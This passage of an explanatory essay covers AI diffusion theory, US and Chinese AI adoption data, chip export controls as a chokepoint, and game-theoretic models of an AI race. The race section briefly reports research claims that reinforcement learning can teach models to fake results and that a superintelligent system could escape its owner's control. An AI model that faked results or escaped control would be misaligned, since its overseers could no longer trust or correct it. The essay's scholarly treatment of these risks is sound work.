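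China has adopted some technologies very quickly, including high-speed rail and online shopping, but Ding considers these exceptions. A central government can build a railway, but thousands of small and medium-sized businesses have to decide how to use AI. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that the more China returns to party-led development, the less effectively it will adopt AI. The book concludes that the United States is currently better placed to develop the skills AI requires. It therefore advises Washington to worry less about breakthroughs leaking to China and to keep admitting the Chinese students who enlarge America's pool of AI engineers.

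### Armed forces and national capacity

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, apply similar reasoning to war. Theories of military innovation usually deal with fairly narrow technologies, such as nuclear weapons or the aircraft carriers in Horowitz's account. Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity, steam engines and computers changed armed forces more deeply, through what they call general-purpose military transformations. These transformations have broad effects that arrive late. Many of the effects are indirect, because a more productive civilian economy can supply more and better equipment. Armed forces gain most when they can draw on a strong industrial base in the new technology. Ding and Dafoe develop these propositions through a case study of electricity, and they think AI will plausibly cause a transformation of the same kind.

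If this is right, the depth of the industry behind a military AI system matters more than any single system, and China may benefit less than it seems to from a state that can direct its companies. In a working paper on civil-military integration, Ding compared how much the defence and commercial sectors within each country share research, know-how, facilities and finance. He found that China lags significantly behind the United States in using shared technologies, facilities and personnel efficiently, although many American policymakers believe the opposite.

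Neither argument rules out a sudden military shock. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A breakthrough in finding submarines, of the kind OpenAI's staff imagine, could undermine deterrence before AI had raised productivity.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a preprint posted by the American Political Science Association in August 2026, argues that AI could alter how fast rival states rise or decline. Power transition theory treats a state's power as the product of its demographic, economic and political capacity, and the preprint argues that AI affects all three because it is a general-purpose technology. An ageing country, for example, might lose less from a shrinking workforce if AI did more of the work. The argument is conceptual, so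 it suggests effects for researchers to look for but does not establish whether AI favours China or the United States.

### Critics and Ding's replies

The journal *Asia Policy* published a set of reviews of Ding's book, with his reply, in October 2025. Drezner mainly objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be certain that AI is the next general-purpose technology, and if green technology turned out to have wider uses, a country would probably need different institutions to spread it. Ding responds that early identification is imperfect but possible. The economist Sergio Petralia, for instance, takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technological classes they fall into. A high count suggests a general-purpose technology. This partly answers the objection, since a government could use such a measure to choose what to fund, but it still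 would not know how large the gains would be.

Drezner also doubts that politicians can act on a theory in which the causes of a power transition precede it by decades. Ding cites the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the American semiconductor law of 2022, as the right kind of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full. He adds that even short-sighted leaders can avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students. He says his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers, and he leaves it to policymakers to use the answer.

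Drezner's third objection is that the book is "devoid of politics". New technology creates losers as well as winners, and the book contains little about how governments deal with them. Ding concedes that this needs more research and offers a hypothesis. Policies that help one leading industry benefit a small group with a strong reason to lobby, while the benefits of broad technical education are spread thinly. Decentralised systems may cope with this better, because local institutions can respond to changing demand for skills without waiting for a national decision.

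David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch the United States because its population was much smaller. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American GDP per head to match the United States in total output. Ding replies that efficiency matters as well as size. In the first half of the 1990s, Japan's GDP per head peaked at about 85 per cent of the American figure and its total GDP reached 71 per cent. China's total GDP is now about 65 per cent of America's, and China is further behind on productivity, so by this comparison it has further to go than Japan had at its peak.

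Ding describes Japan as having half the American population. With 85 per cent of American GDP per head, its total GDP would be only about 43 per cent of America's. The 71 per cent figure must therefore use a different conversion method, probably market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong, so the comparison between Japan and China on total GDP depends heavily on exchange rates. Ding's point about efficiency is better supported, because China's 65 per cent of American GDP, spread over four times as many people, is about 16 per cent of American GDP per head.

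Kang also cites a figure from Ding's own book, which attributes 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity. Critics of East Asian growth used to say that it came only from adding workers and machines, and Kang thinks the figure shows that China may have more potential to innovate and catch up than those critics thought. Ding does not reply to this point. One possible answer is that moving a farmer into a factory raises measured productivity across the economy even if neither the farm nor the factory improves its methods. China has already used up much of that source of growth, and Ding told ChinaTalk that the benefits of urbanisation and a young workforce were fading. The 78 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about how well China will spread AI, but it counts against any claim that China has been generally bad at raising productivity.

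Wei and Solingen want a way to tell in advance which institutions work, since Ding's book tends to identify good ones by whether diffusion followed. Ding admits that he does not specify the institutions' exact form, which has ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says their function has stayed the same. Leaving the form open makes the theory less useful for prediction, because if China trains AI workers in a new way and then succeeds, a defender could simply classify the new method as good skill infrastructure.

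Wei and Solingen also think the book pays too little attention to the world outside each country's borders. A firm cannot adopt AI if another government has cut off the chips, software or cloud services it depends on. Ding's reply does not address this problem, which matters a great deal for China because its companies have struggled to get enough advanced chips.

### What the adoption figures show

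Victor Seow, a historian of technology and the roundtable's remaining reviewer, asks what counts as successful uptake and who decides. American data on AI show why the question matters. The best long-running source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) recounts that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. The bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 per cent and made it not directly comparable with earlier ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17 to 20 per cent from December to May. The figure had reached 24.6 per cent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according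 to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's data.

Other measures give much higher numbers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function, autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same months, weighting each firm by its number of employees | 32% |
| US businesses paying for an AI product or service, September 2026 | More than half |
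| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia actively using AI, according to their executives | 69% |

The employment-weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The payment figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), and the last row from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Much of the difference between the figures comes from firm size. In the Census data released on 22 October, which Willison charted as a running average in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. The smaller firms are particularly important in Ding's theory.

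American adoption looks faster than the theory's historical examples. The Census figure rose by about seven percentage points in the eleven months after the bureau changed the question. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2029, less than twenty years after the breakthroughs in deep learning that began the current period. Firms have also slightly underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. Those surveyed up to May expected use to reach 20 to 23 per cent within six months. The comparison favours AI, though, because a firm counts as an adopter if someone there used a chatbot once in two weeks, whereas a factory that went electric had to rebuild its production line.

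The evidence on results fits Ding's prediction better. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. One would expect wide use and small early gains in the first phase of a general-purpose technology, but also if AI turned out to be less useful than its makers hope. Researchers cannot yet use these surveys to distinguish between the two explanations.

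None of these figures shows whether the United States is ahead of China. China's State Council made adoption a national goal in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Those targets do not measure the share of firms that use AI, so they cannot be compared with the Census results. For a proper comparison, researchers would need to ask representative samples of firms in both countries the same questions, including how much of their work AI does, and report small firms separately. Without such a comparison, Ding's claim of a Chinese deficit in AI rests mostly on evidence from older technologies and on university counts.

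### What would count against the theory

China's AI Plus campaign is a useful test because Ding expects top-down campaigns to work poorly for technologies like AI. If small Chinese firms came to use AI as deeply as American ones do, despite China's narrower base of trained engineers, that would count against his account of institutions. The broader claim that diffusion decides economic leadership could still be right, with China benefiting. That claim would fail if one country adopted AI more widely than its rivals for many years without growing more productive relative to them, or if the country with the best models pulled far ahead economically while other countries used AI just as widely.

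A more basic challenge is that AI might spread without the people Ding's mechanism depends on. Collins suggested to Ding that a few experts at a few companies might be able to supply everyone, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Ding acknowledged that his timescale might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". Wei and Solingen go further and ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. If an AI agent could study a small manufacturer's operations, adapt a model to them and maintain it, a country would need far fewer ordinary engineers to adopt AI. Its supply of computing power and electricity might then matter more than how many engineers its colleges train.

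Employment surveys show little sign of this so far. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's supplement for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and decreases. But a firm that used an AI agent instead of hiring its first AI engineer would also report no change. Better evidence would be whether firms in places with few engineers are catching up with the rest. Even if they are, adoption could remain slow because managers would still have to reorganise work and regulators to approve it. The delay would then be real, as Ding argues, but its main cause would be different from the one he gives.

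## The case that power lies in controlling what rivals need

Wei and Solingen object to Ding that a firm cannot adopt AI if another government has cut off its chips. This objection leads to a different view of power, in which a state gains most by controlling something its rivals need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The best-known version is Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). The title phrase refers to a state using its control over network hubs to spy on others or cut them off. The paper opens with President Trump's decision in May 2018 to reimpose sanctions on Iran. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms with no presence in the United States, and those firms took them seriously largely because so much of the world's finance runs through America.

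### Why networks have hubs

Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected globalisation to make countries depend on one another in many directions, and lopsided relationships to even out over time. Farrell and Newman argued that the main economic networks had instead become more lopsided. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. As it grows, newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because a service is more useful when many others use it and because the operators of busy nodes learn more. A few nodes become hubs, and then nobody gains by moving to a rival service, even a better one, unless enough others move at the same time.

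SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments, developed in this way. The New York bank later called Citibank was building its own messaging system, and European banks and American competitors worried about depending on it, so in 1973 they set up SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. In 1977, the year of its first message, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 hardly any large bank could do without SWIFT, which had some 11,000 users in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

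Firms built these hubs to save money, not to give governments a weapon. Many of the hubs are in the United States because American companies led the industries that grew fastest in the latest wave of globalisation.

### Watching and cutting off

A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and made extensive plans to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies.

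Farrell and Newman distinguish this kind of power from having a large market or being another country's only supplier. A country with a large market can stop a foreign firm from selling there, while one that controls a hub can stop two foreign parties from dealing with each other.

A state can use a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could monitor other states and cut them off, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. European governments could monitor less because privacy laws limit the data that internet companies may collect or keep.

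*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of "a bargaining advantage over others". This qualification is important for AI chips because a government must be willing to restore supply if it wants to bargain, but has no reason to if it wants to hold a rival back.

### How American law reaches chips made abroad

Farrell and Newman's theory fits the chip industry fairly well, although they did not study chips and mentioned global supply chains only as an area where similar processes seemed to be at work. Chip production has hubs, but they arose more from the enormous cost of factories and decades of accumulated know-how than from each new customer making the network more useful to the next. Two of the most important hubs, TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines, are also not American.

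Washington extends its authority to foreign-made items through foreign direct product rules. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), each rule has two parts. The "product scope" defines which items the rule covers, based on the American technology or software behind them. The other part specifies the destination, the use or the buyer. If an item meets both tests, the seller needs an American licence, even if the item never enters the United States.

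If a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the order needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The licence is required because TSMC depends on American tools and software and the chip is going to China. TSMC has good reason to comply, because it could otherwise lose access to tools its whole business relies on. Companies can still evade the controls. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a think-tank paper, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million components for its Ascend AI processors. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the deception.

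### The controls from 2022 to 2025

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau's rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. CSIS lists the rule's main aims as cutting China's AI developers off from high-end chips and preventing China from designing and making its own or building the machines to make them. These aims involve denying China technology rather than bargaining with it.

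BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 and described the changes as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. From November 2023, an exporter also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026.

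The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls a second time in December 2024. It added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. It also restricted more chipmaking equipment and some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and wrote new foreign direct product rules to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips.

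In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and it put a new control on the trained parameters of some closed models. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

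The Trump administration was less consistent about chips for China itself. Nvidia had designed a weaker processor, the H20, to comply with the Biden-era limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and cleared them again three months later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump personally, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to have none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a television interviewer that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that his remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and that China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later. In late 2025 Trump nevertheless agreed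 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip.

### What the United States allows in December 2026

The terms for the H200 are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns data centres outside China. Together they produce the following position:

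| Transaction | US policy |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X or weaker controlled chips, shipped from the United States to a buyer in China | BIS decides case by case |
| More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre processors, to China | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in another country | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Advanced chips for a data centre anywhere that supplies Chinese companies with significant computing power | Licence needed above a threshold |
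| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers |

An exporter who wants case-by-case review must show that sales to China will not delay any American order. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. BIS learns from this list who will use the chips, which is a modest panopticon effect. But the chokepoint effect can undermine the panopticon effect. CSIS reports that American and allied chip firms have lost so much Chinese business that they can no longer follow China's chip industry as closely.

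Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Previously, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a foreign data centre without importing any chips. Total processing performance measures how much arithmetic chips can do per second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers. The January rule allows chips into China only if they score below 21,000, so about 570 chips near that limit would reach the November threshold, which is a small number for AI work. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

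Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Lutnick considered the five added countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for chips being diverted elsewhere. A 2018 law allowed BIS to impose the rule without first asking for public comment. Farrell and Newman say a state needs this kind of legal authority, but officials have used it to speed exports as well as restrict them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. When the bureau announced the November restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing them.

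### What China lets in

BIS approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had applied to send 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which also reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

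Many of the chips have not reached mainland China. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was Beijing's import approval.

Beijing has let in small lots of H200 chips. In August, Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, relayed a report that the two companies had each received 10,000. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about as many. Most of the chips that the United States allows each company to buy have to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Analysts quoted in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*,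 think Beijing wants to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly want companies to use Chinese processors to run finished models (inference).

This policy is expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with American rules. Beijing's willingness to bear this cost is a problem for Lutnick's strategy, because selling chips creates dependence only if the buyers' government allows it.

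### Rare earths and China's draft AI controls

China also controls hubs, including the refining of rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for motors, electronics and weapons. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with about 70 per cent of world capacity.

Beijing used this position in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the Trump administration extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, which brought many more Chinese firms under American controls. Ten days later Beijing introduced new licensing requirements for rare-earth oxides, metals and magnet products. After emergency talks in Busan, South Korea, the two governments suspended their measures for a year. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended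 the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026.

The suspension is the clearest American concession to Chinese pressure over rare earths. The evidence linking that pressure to chip sales is weaker. The H20 decision came months before the October controls and followed Nvidia's lobbying. The H200 decision came after trade talks with China, but Nvidia's commercial interests and Lutnick's strategy also favored it.

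On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

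If China adopts the draft, it will have legal authority like that of BIS, but not yet much of a chokepoint. The strongest models are American, and anyone who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep running it. The controls could matter more if foreign companies came to rely on Chinese models that Beijing then kept from public release.

### Whose leverage would last longer

Farrell and Newman argued in 2025 that the United States now faces the kind of economic coercion it has used against others. The Busan truce supports their argument, because China withheld supplies that American industry could not quickly replace, and Washington suspended a rule it had just issued. Phenomenal World judged China better placed to win a war of attrition over supply chains.

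Camba asks which country's leverage would last longer if both pushed their advantages to the limit, and answers that America's would. The argument compares the two on five dimensions:

| | China's rare earths | America's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Strongest at first; high prices then make new mines and refineries worthwhile | Controls keep China from learning by working with the most advanced chips and tools |
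| Replaceability | Other countries have ore and know how to refine it | American and allied firms control about 90 per cent of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises costs for China's own magnet and motor makers | Performance limits single out particular chips |
| Feedback | Each use strengthens foreign support for alternative suppliers | Chinese purchases of permitted chips help pay for the next American generation |
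| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs burden Chinese refining | Large companies and deep capital markets support the American industry |

Good evidence supports the case on rare earths. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan responded by finding other suppliers and building permanent capacity. Companies in Australia, Canada and Norway are now developing mines or refineries. Camba expects these projects to weaken China's position significantly by the early 2030s if they open as planned, but accepts that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will take longer because refining them depends almost entirely on China. American defence stockpiles would sustain some production for several months.

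Those dates matter because a government in a trade dispute has to think about the next few months. Rare earth controls also have an immediate effect that chip controls lack, because a car factory needs new magnets every day, whereas a data centre can keep using the chips it already has for years. China's leverage could therefore force concessions now even if it fades within a decade, so Farrell and Newman's claim is compatible with Camba's.

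Camba's case on chips is less convincing. Camba's feedback argument is that coercion drives foreign governments to develop alternatives to Chinese minerals, but Camba gives less weight to China's efforts to replace American chips. Camba also assumes that Chinese companies will keep buying American processors and so finance their own dependence. Camba expected a lack of substitutes and a weak economy to make it hard for Beijing to limit those purchases. Ten months later, Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports, despite the shortage.

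### Building around a chokepoint

The theory's main difficulty is that using a chokepoint gives others a reason to build around it. Farrell and Newman acknowledged this in 2019, when they said that the "potential overuse" of these tools and the responses of targeted states needed study. In their own history, Germany responded to Britain's hold over undersea cables by trying to develop wireless communication, and fear of dependence was enough to make the founders of SWIFT act.

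Chinese companies have reacted in the same way. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019. CSIS reports that a later Huawei smartphone series contained 33 components from China and five from abroad. ChangXin Memory Technologies raised China's share of the world memory-chip market from almost nothing to 5 per cent in five years. Controls also deprive American chip companies of revenue they need for research. Still, the high price of smuggled H200s suggests that China cannot yet match the best foreign chips.

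Some chokepoints are harder to evade than others. Chips are small and made by the million, so smugglers can hide them in ordinary shipments. Camba cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced processors into China in 2024, though the plausible range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number, and hard to install and maintain without the manufacturer's help. CSIS therefore thinks controls on equipment are more likely to work, but they depend on other governments because companies such as ASML are outside the United States.

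Washington cannot remove China's incentive to keep investing in its own chips just by resuming sales of American ones. The United States halted and restored H20 sales within three months, and no president can bind the next one to keep supplying China. This is a commercial example of Fearon's commitment problem. Western governments have the same reason to keep building refineries while China is still exporting rare earths.

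## The case that racing is itself the main danger

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, and American export controls are meant to hold China back. Other scholars think both countries should worry more about the race than about who wins it. They argue that each government fears coming second, so it spends less time on testing and safeguards than it would without a rival. Because both do this, neither gains on the other, and both end up with systems more likely to fail, although both would rather have been careful. The reasoning resembles the security dilemma, except that part of the danger to each state comes from its own technology.

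*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state racing to superintelligence runs three risks: it may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new and would harm the winner as much as the loser. Racing makes it more likely by leaving less time and money for alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Racing governments also keep secrets, which hampers joint safety research. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious can decide the outcome for everyone.

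Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the idea of superintelligence. His chapter "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster," in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), starts from how companies build AI. Companies train models on more data than people can check, and they understand little of what happens inside the models. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and can teach it to fake them. Making such a system safe takes time, and developers are rewarded for being first. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. By then, the corner-cutting that now produces flawed consumer products could cause a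 national security failure.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main assumption behind racing also implies that racing is dangerous. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, and fast improvement leaves engineers little time to adapt their controls. A rival that foresaw the advantage might attack, and whoever commanded the system could use it against fellow citizens, as Davidson also fears. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to officials who want only a general lead in technology.

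### Two versions of the game

Whether two states can avoid a race depends on what each would gain by racing alone. Suppose each chooses between caution and racing, and scores the results from its own point of view:

| | Both careful | It races, rival is careful | It is careful, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone pays | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Racing alone backfires | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

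If a state benefits from racing alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a racing one. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 2, though both could have had 3 by being careful. Promises to be careful do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

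Now suppose that racing against a careful rival yields only 2, because accidents hurt the racer too. Caution is then the best reply to caution, and racing is still the best reply to racing. If a state thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, caution is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, and racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, so caution is better if *q* is above one half. This is Jervis's stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Neither state is tempted any longer to race against a careful rival, but each may still race because it fears the other will.

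Most of the argument about racing is about how much a state gains by racing alone. Changing that one payoff can turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better to race whatever its rival does, into a game in which restraint can be rational. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But they chose the numbers to fit their account of the dangers. If a lone racer got 11 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

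They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent risk that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Holding back becomes the better choice only if something, such as inspections, lowers the risk of China building one to below 10 per cent.

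Abraham, Kavner and Moon are more pessimistic in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, incentives favour speed until the players can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the risks and knows that the other does too.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate which game applies under different conditions. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Losing control costs both states *C*. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses causes none. If its rival is pausing, a state should pause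 too when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e<sup>−(1 − *s*)/*σ*</sup>) × *L* − 1

Here *s* is the racer's chance of avoiding disaster (0.85), *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and *L* is the state's chance of losing if it and its rival behave alike. A similar formula gives the point at which the state should pause even if its rival races.

Two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1) both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the contest is a stag hunt, and each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Reducing the winner's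 advantage (*W*) to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The result can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both states raced or both paused. At costs between about 1 and 3.7, the leader then pauses, because it gives up little by doing so when it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it.

The model has two important limits. A state that pauses can still win, so the "pause" behaves more like a slow and perfectly safe project than a ban on building superintelligence. The model also treats the competition as a one-time decision. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

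Above all, nobody has measured *C*, and its effect depends on how high political leaders think it is. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. People who faced similar choices in the past disagreed. When physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration cites the risk of falling behind as a reason not to regulate AI.

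### How much safety racers give up

In an older model, developers can reduce safety gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

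A small cut in safety makes a team slightly more likely to win and its AI slightly more likely to cause a disaster. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, this happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Setting *μ* to 1, so that the largest possible gap in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

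| | No team knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Unsurprisingly, hostility and extra competitors make things worse, but the effect of information is less obvious. A team has more reason to cut safety if it knows its rival is close behind, because a small cut could then decide the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that two states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may drastically reduce safety if they learn they are close. In their model, public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are very likely to decide the race.

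Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so a disaster is always at least as bad as a rival's victory. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than a victory for the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this second assumption, which allows them to find conditions in which both states pause.

### Safer technology and capable followers

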